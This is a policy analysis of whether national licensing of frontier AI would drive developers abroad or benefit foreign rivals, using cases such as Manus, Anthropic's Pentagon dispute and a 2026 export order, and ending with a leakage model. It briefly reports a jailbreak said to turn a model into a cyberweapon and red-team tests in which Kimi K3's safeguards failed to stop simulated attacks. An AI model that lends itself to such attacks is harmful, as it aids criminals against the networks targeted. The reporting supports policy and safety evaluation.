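Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, began in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In March 2025 it launched an AI agent, a program that does tasks such as web research and report writing on its own. That July the company announced that it had moved to Singapore. According to Chinese press reports at the time, it had about 120 staff in China, and about 40 of them, mostly engineers, moved. The company laid off many of the others.

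Manus seems to have moved to Singapore because of American rules rather than Chinese ones, according to *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026). The United States largely bars its investors from funding Chinese AI companies, and the Treasury was reportedly looking into an investment in Manus by Benchmark, a Silicon Valley firm. A Singaporean company could also buy advanced Nvidia chips more easily. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether strict rules at home drive companies out, but good evidence about what happens to a company after it leaves.

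In late December 2025 Meta announced that it had bought Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion, and that the start-up would close its operations in China. Chinese authorities soon opened a review, noting that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology. They also barred two of its founders from leaving China, according to a Financial Times report that Gordon cites. On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, blocked the purchase and told the companies to undo it. By then Manus employees had joined Meta's AI team, and investors such as Tencent had received their money.

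Meta complied. By June it had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reported that Manus warned some users in August that it would delete everything they had generated since its sale on 29 December. By early September the founding team was running an independent company again, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). It was still based in Singapore, but its ownership was unsettled, and China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions talk of Tencent becoming the largest shareholder.

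Manus could move within months because most of its value was in a few dozen engineers and their code. It built its agent on other companies' models, so it did not need a training cluster. A frontier developer could not move that way. The case fits the possibility that start-ups will leave while established developers stay.

China retained leverage over Manus after the move because its police could still reach the founders. Meta may also have wanted to avoid a fight because it sells a great deal of advertising to Chinese exporters. Beijing reversed the sale but not the relocation, and Manus continues to develop its agent in Singapore. That outcome may satisfy a government that wanted to keep a technology out of American hands, but it would be a failure for one that wanted to inspect how the company builds and tests its products.

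The block may also lead other founders to leave earlier. Gordon expects some Chinese entrepreneurs to set up overseas from the beginning, since a company that waits until it is valuable may no longer be able to leave. Bloomberg reported in April that Beijing was considering requiring AI companies to get approval before taking American investment, which would strengthen the incentive to start abroad. These early departures are hard to count because the companies never existed in China.

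### OpenAI's warnings to Europe and California

In May 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but might stop operating in the EU if it could not. European politicians objected, and two days later Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. That September the company announced an office in Dublin. The act became law in 2024 with duties for the developers of general-purpose models, and in 2025 OpenAI signed the voluntary code of practice for meeting them.

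Altman was talking about withdrawing from the European market to avoid a law whose text was not yet final. OpenAI did its research in San Francisco and had no European laboratory to relocate. If it had left Europe, it would have lost customers and still faced the same rules on its work in California.

In August 2024, OpenAI wrote to California state senator Scott Wiener that his bill, SB 1047, would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The bill would have required developers of very expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Wiener replied that moving would not help developers, because the bill covered any that did business in California, wherever they were headquartered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters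 in San Francisco.

These episodes do not show that the firms were bluffing. The strict California bill never took effect, so nobody knows which firms would have left. Companies do sometimes carry out such threats. Elon Musk threatened to move Tesla's headquarters out of California during a dispute over pandemic closures in 2020, and moved it to Texas the following year. Tesla kept its California factory and later opened an engineering headquarters in the state. Moving to Texas would not exempt a developer from a federal licence, however.

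AI companies have already tried to use relocation as leverage against regulation, according to an essay by Redwood Research. Governments can discount such warnings, as Wiener did, when the rule would still apply to the company after it moved. The warnings deserve more attention when the rule depends on where the work takes place and the company has begun to sign leases elsewhere.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

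Anthropic had a stronger grievance against its government than OpenAI did. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two later disagreed over how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to agree. A senior official told Semafor that if Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to compel it to supply its models. Hegseth would also label the company a supply chain risk, according to Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. The threats were inconsistent, since the government would be labeling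 Claude a danger while forcing Anthropic to supply it as essential to the military. Anthropic refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026).

Some Europeans hoped that Anthropic would now come to them, but the most concrete approach was a modest one from Britain. Shah (2026) reported in *Britain woos Anthropic expansion after US defence clash, FT says* that British officials had drawn up proposals ranging from a larger London office to a second stock listing there. None required Anthropic to move its headquarters. PYMNTS reported that one person familiar with the talks called the second listing aspirational and unlikely. Anthropic already had around 200 employees in Britain (AI News, 2026).

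Anthropic went to court instead. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the blacklisting in March. The Pentagon had relied on two legal designations, and the San Francisco court found one unlawful in August. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon could therefore keep restricting Claude in military work, including work by contractors. Less than two months after losing that case, Anthropic sold shares to the public in the United States.

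Leicht had argued in March that a foreign offer would give Anthropic no leverage, because the administration knew the company could not leave. A well-publicized offer might even have harmed Anthropic by letting officials portray it as disloyal and forcing it to reject the idea in public. Anthropic's conduct since then fits that argument.

This case is only a moderate test of the lock-in view, however, because Anthropic lost just one group of customers to the blacklisting. The blacklisting did not restrict the company from training its models or selling them to other customers, and its revenue kept growing quickly. A developer that could not legally release its next model at home would have a much stronger reason to leave.

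### American powers to block a move

Woodruff's claim that the president could stop a departure rests on two statutes. One is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which supports the Export Administration Regulations. The Commerce Department enforces these regulations, which already cover advanced AI chips. They treat taking a controlled item out of the country as an export even if its owner keeps it, so a developer would need a licence to ship its own chips to its own building in Toronto. The department can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a new licence requirement immediately and without public consultation.

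The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president must first declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. A company setting up in another country could hardly avoid such transactions, because it would have to pay a landlord and a power company there. People who break either law can go to prison.

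| What the developer would take | How the government could stop it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips it owns | Refuse an export licence | Does not stop it using chips already abroad |
| New chips | Press manufacturers that rely on American equipment and software | Takes effect slowly if the developer has a stockpile |
| Model weights | Send an "is informed" letter | No standing rule lists weights as a controlled item |
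| Money | Freeze assets and block foreign transactions | Needs a declared emergency with a foreign source |
| Staff | Restrict the technology they can share | Cannot generally stop Americans from emigrating |

The government's position is strongest on chips, which developers depend on most. Its position on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is less certain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a Biden administration rule would have added weights to the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. The emergency powers act also exempts "informational materials", and a developer could argue that weights qualify. Courts have ruled against the tariffs that President Trump based on that act. Woodruff thinks this matters little here, because tariffs are taxes and the act plainly allows the president to block transactions.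 That seems right, though the ruling shows that judges will not accept every use of the act.

The United States can limit what its citizens do abroad, though it has nothing quite like the exit bans that China used on Manus's founders. In October 2022 the Commerce Department required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, and several equipment makers quickly withdrew their American staff. A similar rule could stop Anthropic's American engineers from rebuilding Claude for a new company in Paris.

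If a developer trained in a rented data centre abroad, the government would have to rely on its powers over weights and remote access to act against it, and those are its least certain powers.

### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

The Commerce Department tested some of these powers on 12 June 2026, ten days after the president signed an executive order disclaiming any authority to license models. It sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, unless the department granted a licence. The ban applied in every country and covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to switch both models off for everyone to be sure of complying.

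The government was worried about a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both sides (reportedly Amazon, an investor in Anthropic) had shown how to turn Fable into something like a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

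The legal basis for the order was weak in places. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter cited a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about exports that could help foreign military intelligence. That rule covers particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order also shut out Canadians and Germans. The order treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although the user never receives the weights. The Commerce Department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

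The department eased the order on 26 June, letting a list of about 100 approved organisations use Mythos again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. In return, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). OpenAI had meanwhile agreed, at the government's request, to release its next model to a small group of partners first.

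For a few weeks, the United States had something close to a licensing requirement for AI releases, without a statute or a published standard. Anthropic said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law. Such a process would have to settle whether the government should control any model with a dangerous capability or only one that lets an adversary do something it could not already do with other models, a question Hoefer (2026) raises in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. Anthropic's defence depended on the second approach. A developer that cannot tell which approach officials will take has a reason to keep some of its work abroad.

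Such controls can also drive out the people they are meant to keep. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write that up to 70% of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born, and infer that the order locked most of the laboratories' engineers out of their own models. This overstates the effect, because the ban did not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents. But a researcher on a temporary visa who loses access to the model she is building might well prefer a job in London. The order also gave foreign customers a reason to try models that Washington could not switch off, and several rival developers released such models within days.

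### Whether Washington would stop a move to an ally

The June order supports Woodruff's prediction in two respects. Officials acted against a leading American company within days of learning about the problem, on legal grounds that many lawyers doubted. They also made no exception for allies. The British government was trying to attract Anthropic at the time, but British citizens lost access too.

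The quick reversal is weaker evidence against Woodruff than it may appear. Switching off the models hurt American customers immediately, which pressured the government to settle. Blocking a shipment of chips to Toronto would not interrupt anyone's service, so officials could keep the block in place for years. On the other hand, although the government restricted Anthropic's models because it thought them dangerous in foreign hands, it might care less about the departure of a company it had already blacklisted. Hegseth responded to the June order by celebrating that the Pentagon had "kicked" Anthropic out of its building.

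Woodruff's historical examples show that the United States is willing to coerce friendly countries. It pressed foreign banks to disclose Americans' accounts, threatened allies to make them enforce chip controls against China, and used sanctions to stop European companies from trading with Iran. But none of these cases involved an American company that wanted to move to an allied country.

A closer precedent comes from tax. In the 2010s several American companies, including the medical-device maker Medtronic, merged with smaller Irish firms and moved their legal headquarters to Ireland. The government let a number of these moves through. But when Pfizer planned the largest, a $160 billion merger with Allergan, the Treasury tightened its tax rules in April 2016, and Pfizer abandoned the deal two days later. The government was thus willing to obstruct a move to a friendly country. Most of the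 companies that had already moved kept their managers and laboratories in the United States, however, so less was at stake than if a frontier AI developer left.

The evidence on gradual moves is mixed. Woodruff cites a Biden-era rule that would have required certain companies to keep at least half their compute in the United States, but the Trump administration dropped it. President Trump has reportedly shown interest in banning American firms from building AI data centres abroad, which suggests the government might still restrict such moves. OpenAI has committed to making London its largest research centre outside the United States, and the US government does not appear to have objected.

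Woodruff is probably right about a company that announces it is moving entirely, even to Canada or Britain. The argument is less convincing for a developer that moves gradually, for example by hiring another 50 researchers in London each quarter and renting a data centre in Norway. Each step would look like ordinary business and would alarm officials less than the departure of a company like Lockheed Martin.

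### How the EU AI Act reaches foreign developers

A government that cannot stop a developer from leaving may still be able to regulate it afterwards. The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing such a model on the market there.

The act places its heaviest duties on developers of models that it classes as posing systemic risk. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations poses such a risk. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, or fine the developer up to 3% of its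 annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $900 million.

Some of these duties concern how a developer builds a model as well as how it sells it. For instance, developers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and according to the act's preamble, this applies wherever training took place. This is an attempt to close the gap Google used when it scanned books in the United States. The FDA influences drug trials in Australia in a similar way.

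The EU's AI Act applies mainly to AI placed on the EU market. It does not cover research and testing before release, models built solely for military use, or, generally, models that a company uses only for its own internal work. A separate clause covers foreign AI systems whose output is used in the EU, but the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European customers, staff or bank account. Companies can also choose not to release their models in the EU. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold a new version of its Llama model from the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Europeans remained exposed to any misuse of the model from abroad.

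An American licence could reach further than the EU's act. Most frontier developers are based in the United States, so it can regulate them as American companies wherever they train their models, as well as set conditions on sales. It could also prosecute executives who kept homes and families there. A company could reduce these advantages by moving its headquarters and leaders abroad, but to escape American law completely it would also have to give up a very large market.

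### Whether a government that licenses would also block exit

China regulates AI models at home and restricts the transfer of AI technology abroad. Developers there must pass a security assessment and file their models with the authorities before offering them to the public, and more than 700 models had completed this process by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Beijing also undid the sale of Manus to keep Americans from acquiring Chinese technology. It did not do this to enforce the safety rules, so the case does not establish that one policy leads to the other.

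In the United States, Congress would have to create a licence, while the president controls most of the powers to block a departure. The present administration opposes licensing but was willing to cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models. Its wish to control frontier AI seems to come from concern about national security and would probably continue even if licensing policy changed. A later government that introduced a licence for safety reasons would have another reason to stop developers from leaving, since an unlicensed model built abroad could still harm Americans.

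Governments that fear losing an industry often loosen their rules instead of blocking firms from leaving. American health officials set out to do this when early drug trials moved to Australia. A block is more likely for a frontier AI developer, because such a firm matters more to national security than a small drug company does. Even so, a president who could stop a developer from leaving might find it easier to grant the licence on generous terms. The developer would stay, but much of the protection the rules provided would be lost.

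Congress could reduce its dependence on the president by extending the licensing law to American companies and their subsidiaries wherever they train. The law could also require permission before a developer moves the weights of a frontier model abroad or trains one on foreign chips. These changes would settle the doubts about remote access that surrounded the June order, and developers would know in advance what they could do overseas. The president's appointees would still decide whether to grant permission, however, and they could let a favoured company go.

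## Whether foreign developers would fill the gap

If an American licensing requirement delayed American models, foreign developers would probably gain customers, but there is little evidence that they would build better models. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly three to eight months. Chinese developers rely partly on American chips and on the outputs of American models, so a requirement that slowed American developers might slow them too.

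### How far behind the followers are

Analysts measure the gap in several ways. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days that open-weight models took to reach scores the best closed models had already achieved. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, compares publicly released models on benchmarks, or standard tests. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into a single scale. *On Kimi K3*, by the blogger thezvi, also considers how well a model works in practice. Researchers at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, have made their own internal estimate, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

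| Models | Date | Lag behind the US frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Leading Chinese models (Epoch AI) | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 (thezvi) | July 2026 | at least 4 months, probably 6 |
| DeepSeek's models (its own researchers) | October 2026 | 3–6 months |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | December 2026 | 93 days |

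China's lag seems to have shortened this year, although the estimates cover different models and use different methods. Evidence about other countries is thinner and older. In Epoch AI's figures, a model from the French company Mistral scored lower in May 2025 than OpenAI's o1-mini had nearly eight months earlier.

### Why the measures disagree

Developers release models in steps, so a follower rarely gets exactly the score that a leader once had. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three ways to measure the lag despite this, which can give very different answers. Suppose the best American model scores 150 in January, a new one scores 157 in July, and a Chinese model scores 152 in October. The Chinese model is nine months behind if the lag is counted from the January model, which it beats, and three months behind if counted from the July model, which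 it has not matched. A straight line through the American scores passes 152 in late February, which makes the lag about seven months.

News reports often give the gap between American and Chinese AI as a percentage, which makes it sound smaller than it does in months. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed", with an American lead of 2.7% in March. But a gap of 3% can represent several months of work. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158, a difference of about 3%, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September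 2024, so five points is a little over four months of progress.

If the frontier speeds up, a lag in months can also shrink while the gap in ability grows. Epoch AI found that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months and eight points since January 2026. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, gaining eight points would take about seven months, so the frontier has probably been advancing faster.

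The gap varies by task as well. Kimi K3 came first in a ranking of website code based on people's votes, but it solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Some American models solve close to 90% of them, according to The Decoder. Chinese models may cope less well with unfamiliar tasks than their published scores imply, according to gleech. These comparisons also leave out models that American developers have built but not released, so the real frontier is further ahead.

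Tests of dangerous abilities matter most for a licence meant to prevent catastrophes. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, on 41 flaws in browser software, K3 never gained full control of its target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. However, K3 completed the network attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. This suggests that a model months behind the frontier can still help a criminal, although the simulated network had no active defenders.

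### What rivals gained after the June order

The rivals view predicts that customers who cannot get an American model, or who fear losing it, will choose a foreign one. The foreign developer would then earn more, attract investors and researchers, and build better models. If it published its weights, other companies would build on them and become harder to win back. The closest thing to a test of this prediction is the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models.

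Foreign rivals tried to win customers. The day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and advertised it as available across borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese developer, promoted its own model as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser regard all three as responses to the order, but the order affected at most their timing and advertising, because a leading model takes much longer than a few days to train.

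The release of Kimi K3 also does not show that the order helped Moonshot. The company released the model on 16 July, less than five weeks after the order, so it must have done most of the work before June. According to Fortune (2026), analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027, so they had underestimated the company.

The most striking evidence of customers switching comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models through one account. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of the traffic among its top models in 2026. They published these figures on 1 July, less than three weeks after the order, so most of the rise probably came before it. They did not compare usage before and after the order. OpenRouter also attracts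 customers who shop around, and its figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The Chinese firms' models are cheap, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the open-weight ones without paying the developer. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have both built national models on Alibaba's Qwen, which gives the company influence but not necessarily income.

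Chinese firms earn so little now that a modest number of new customers could greatly increase their revenue. Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). If customers who provide a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue switched to Chinese firms and paid 40% less, the Chinese firms' revenue would rise by about 60%.

Investors raised Z.ai's value from $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 to $65 billion on 17 July, according to CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model. Some of that increase may be due to the June order, but GLM-5.2 was also probably the best open-weight model when it came out. There is no comparable evidence that researchers changed employers because of the order.

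A licence requirement might shift more customers to foreign developers in the market for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall a model after publishing it, so a cautious licensing body might refuse permission. Raschka puts Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far behind as the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the licensing body blocked models like Ergo, companies that want to run a model on their own computers would have even more reason to choose a Chinese one. In *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, Thompson (2026) expects the American frontier developers to be fine but wants the United States to enable open alternatives.

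### Why more customers may not mean better models

Extra income helps a developer only if the developer can spend it on computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. Smuggling has made up some of the shortage. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, though the true number could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

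Chinese developers also rent chips abroad, but since 19 November 2026 a new American rule has required an export licence before Chinese companies can use clusters of about 750 H100s or more in foreign data centres. Moonshot recently cancelled a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia, The News International reported. If Moonshot lost all its overseas computing power, it would expect a year or more between major releases instead of six months, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

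China's government has made the chip shortage worse. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, after Washington allowed some exports of Nvidia's H200 chips, the Chinese government discouraged developers from buying them to create demand for Chinese chips. If its overriding goal were to overtake the United States, it would presumably have let developers buy the better chips.

Chinese developers also learn from American models through distillation, which means training one model on answers generated by a stronger one. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a version of Qwen, according to a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). Distillation is legal and common, but OpenAI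 and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors.

American companies allege that Chinese labs now distill their models on a huge scale. In September Anthropic said it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected campaigns involving Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports a similar accusation against Moonshot. The Information reported that even Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model with the shortest lag in the table, relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to a summary by the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

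Sources disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap between Chinese and American models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms and data mattered too. mtslive points out in *America First* that Chinese laboratories invented several techniques that American ones now use. DeepSeek's researchers estimated that their lag would grow from three to six months to about nine if they lost all access to American models. Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, is already late, and one person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better American safeguards against distillation.

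### China's own filing rule

An American licensing requirement would not apply to Chinese developers, but they already have to pass their own government's security assessment and file a model before offering it to the Chinese public. The product must then display its filing number, and the agency in charge, the Cyberspace Administration of China, can fine, suspend or blacklist a provider.

The assessment is mainly about content. The technical standard that China issued for it in 2024 lists 31 risks, such as text that undermines "core socialist values", discrimination, and violations of privacy or copyright. The standard also tells developers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves, or could help someone write malware or make biological weapons, but it sets no test for these dangers. The 2023 rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they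 do not cover internal use or foreigners who download the weights. Moonshot has to file the services it offers in China, yet Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the British and American testers from using it for simulated attacks.

Graylin and Rosenwasser cite the filing rule as proof that a government can review models before release without holding back a fast-moving industry. Their argument is persuasive for a review that most models pass, but the rule is little evidence of what would happen under a licence strict enough to stop the most capable ones. The rule may matter more as a starting point, since Beijing could add tests for catastrophic risks to a process developers already follow.

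### A delay of weeks and a halt of years

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that, for licence design, the present gap between American and Chinese models matters less than how it would change if American developers slowed down. They separate the capabilities that Chinese developers produce themselves from those they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips or espionage.

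Suppose a licence delays the release of every American model by six weeks, while developers keep training the next one. If Chinese developers depended entirely on American releases, they would start learning from each new model six weeks later, and the gap would stay the same. If they did not depend on them at all, Chinese models would come out on the same dates as before, and the gap would shrink once, by six weeks, because American models came out later. This could be significant, since six weeks is almost half of a 93-day lag.

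Few customers would have reason to switch during such a delay, because the previous American model would still be on sale. The June order, by contrast, took away models that customers were already using, with no warning, so the reaction to it probably overstates how customers would respond to a licence with published deadlines.

A halt of several years would give Chinese developers time to catch up. Suppose the best Chinese model is five points behind on Epoch AI's index, and both countries are gaining 14 points a year. American developers then stop for two years, and none of their customers, investors or staff go to China. Chinese developers can keep learning from existing American models until they catch up, which takes about four months. After that, they progress only as fast as they can on their own.

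| Share of Chinese progress that depends on new American models | Best Chinese model after two years, compared with the level where the US stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 23 points higher |
| Half | about 12 points higher |
| All | the same |

The United States loses its lead in every row, which would alarm anyone who fears a hostile government at the frontier. But without the halt, Chinese developers would have ended up 23 points above the same level. In this example the halt never speeds them up, and it slows them down if they depend on American models at all. None of their progress counts as leakage, because the licence did not cause it.

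The licence could cause leakage through the customers, investors and staff that the example leaves out. These would probably matter little during a delay of weeks, but could matter a great deal over several years, as Chinese models overtook the ones that Americans were still allowed to sell. Nobody has observed a long halt, so the evidence is consistent with anything from a slowdown abroad to a substantial acceleration. The outcome would depend heavily on who got the chips that American developers no longer needed. If export controls kept those chips out of China, Chinese developers would struggle to turn their new income into better models. If Washington let Nvidia sell them to Chinese companies to make up for lost business at home, foreign developers could fill much of the gap.

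## How much risk reduction a national AI licence would keep

A national licence for frontier AI would keep about four fifths of its intended risk reduction if few developers left and foreign rivals expanded only slightly. If many developers left for laxer countries and rivals expanded substantially, the licence could leave the world a little more dangerous than before. Both results come from a simple calculation with assumed numbers, because nobody has measured the most important ones. The calculation still shows which assumptions matter and what each remedy for leakage could achieve.

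### The calculation

The result depends on five quantities. The table gives their values in a mild case and a severe case, with the United States as the home country.

| Symbol | Meaning | Mild case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | Home country's share of world risk from frontier AI before the licence | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| e | Fraction by which the licence cuts the risk from work that stays | 0.4 | 0.4 |
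| m | Fraction of home work that relocates | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| k | Hazard of relocated work, compared with the same work at home without a licence | 1 | 1.5 |
| d | Extra risk from foreign substitution, as a fraction of the original home risk | 0.05 | 0.2 |

Suppose the original risk from American work is 100 units. If no work moved abroad and no foreign rival responded, the licence would remove 40 of them.

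In the mild case, work responsible for 95 of the 100 units of risk stays in the country, and the licence removes 40% of that, or 38 units. The work responsible for the other 5 units moves abroad and remains as dangerous as before. Foreign developers add another 5 units of risk. The net reduction is 33 units instead of 40, so leakage is 7 ÷ 40, or 17.5%. Since American work accounts for three quarters of world risk, world risk falls by about 25% instead of 30%.

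In the severe case, 70 units stay and the licence removes 28 of them. The 30 units that move become 45, because the work is 50% more dangerous in its new location. Foreign developers add another 20. The total rises by 7 units, or about 5% of world risk, and leakage is 117.5%.

The general formula is:

Cut in world risk = s × [e(1 − m) + m(1 − k) − d]

The first term in the brackets is the benefit from work that stays, the second is the change in danger from work that moves, and the third is the extra foreign risk. The intended cut is s × e. Dividing the actual cut by the intended one, and subtracting the result from 1, gives:

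Leakage = m + [m(k − 1) + d] ÷ e

The home country's share of risk, s, affects how much the licence reduces risk, but not the fraction of that reduction lost to leakage. The value of 0.75 for s is the American share of AI computing power in Epoch AI's 2025 data, which is only a rough proxy for the share of risk. If the true share were 0.5, the licence would cut world risk by 16.5% in the mild case, and leakage would still be 17.5%.

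The value of e is also an assumption, and a fairly generous one given how immature AI safety tests are.

Someone who gave the severe case a one-in-five chance, and the mild case the rest, would expect world risk to fall by about 19%. The severe case would need a probability of about 83% to cancel the expected reduction.

### Weak and strict licences

If work moves to an equally dangerous place, a licence loses a share of its risk reduction equal to the share of work that moves, however weak or strong the licence is. Foreign substitution and extra hazard abroad take a larger share from a weak licence, because the formula divides them by e. Each percentage point of d adds 2.5 points of leakage when e = 0.4 and 10 points when e = 0.1. If m and d stayed at 0.05, a licence would have to cut domestic risk by more than about 5% to reduce risk overall.

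A weak licence would normally give developers less reason to leave, so m and d should be smaller too. But a licence that provides little protection can still be a burden, since a slow licensing body with vague standards could delay developers for months while preventing few accidents. The table compares four licences, again with s = 0.75 and invented numbers for the rest.

| Licence | e | m | k | d | Change in world risk | Leakage |
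|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light and quick | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | −7% | 11% |
| Light but slow | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | −3% | 55% |
| Moderate (the mild case) | 0.4 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | −25% | 17.5% |
| Very strict | 0.7 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.2 | −21% | 61% |

The very strict licence most reduces the risk from work that stays in the country, but it reduces world risk by less than the moderate one because it drives more work abroad. A stricter condition is worth adding only if it removes more risk at home than it creates abroad. For example, better protection against theft might make domestic work considerably safer while adding little to a developer's costs, whereas a long waiting period might add a lot to those costs with little gain in safety.

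### What a delay is worth

The formula treats relocated work as restarting abroad immediately. A developer that had to stop work at home and wait for a new data centre would produce no risk from that work while it waited. To allow for this delay, k can be multiplied by the share of the period during which the relocated work is running.

Suppose the work in the severe case stops for two years, roughly the time it takes to build a large data centre in the fastest countries. Over a five-year period, the work runs for three fifths of the time, so the effective value of k falls from 1.5 to 0.9. World risk then falls by about 8% instead of rising by 5%. If foreign rivals also needed two years to expand, world risk would fall by about 14%. Over ten years, the two-year stop matters less, and with no delay for rivals, world risk falls by only 1.5%.

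Many developers could avoid the gap by training at home under the licence until a foreign site was ready. The gap would be longest for a developer that was refused a licence and could not rent a suitable data centre abroad.

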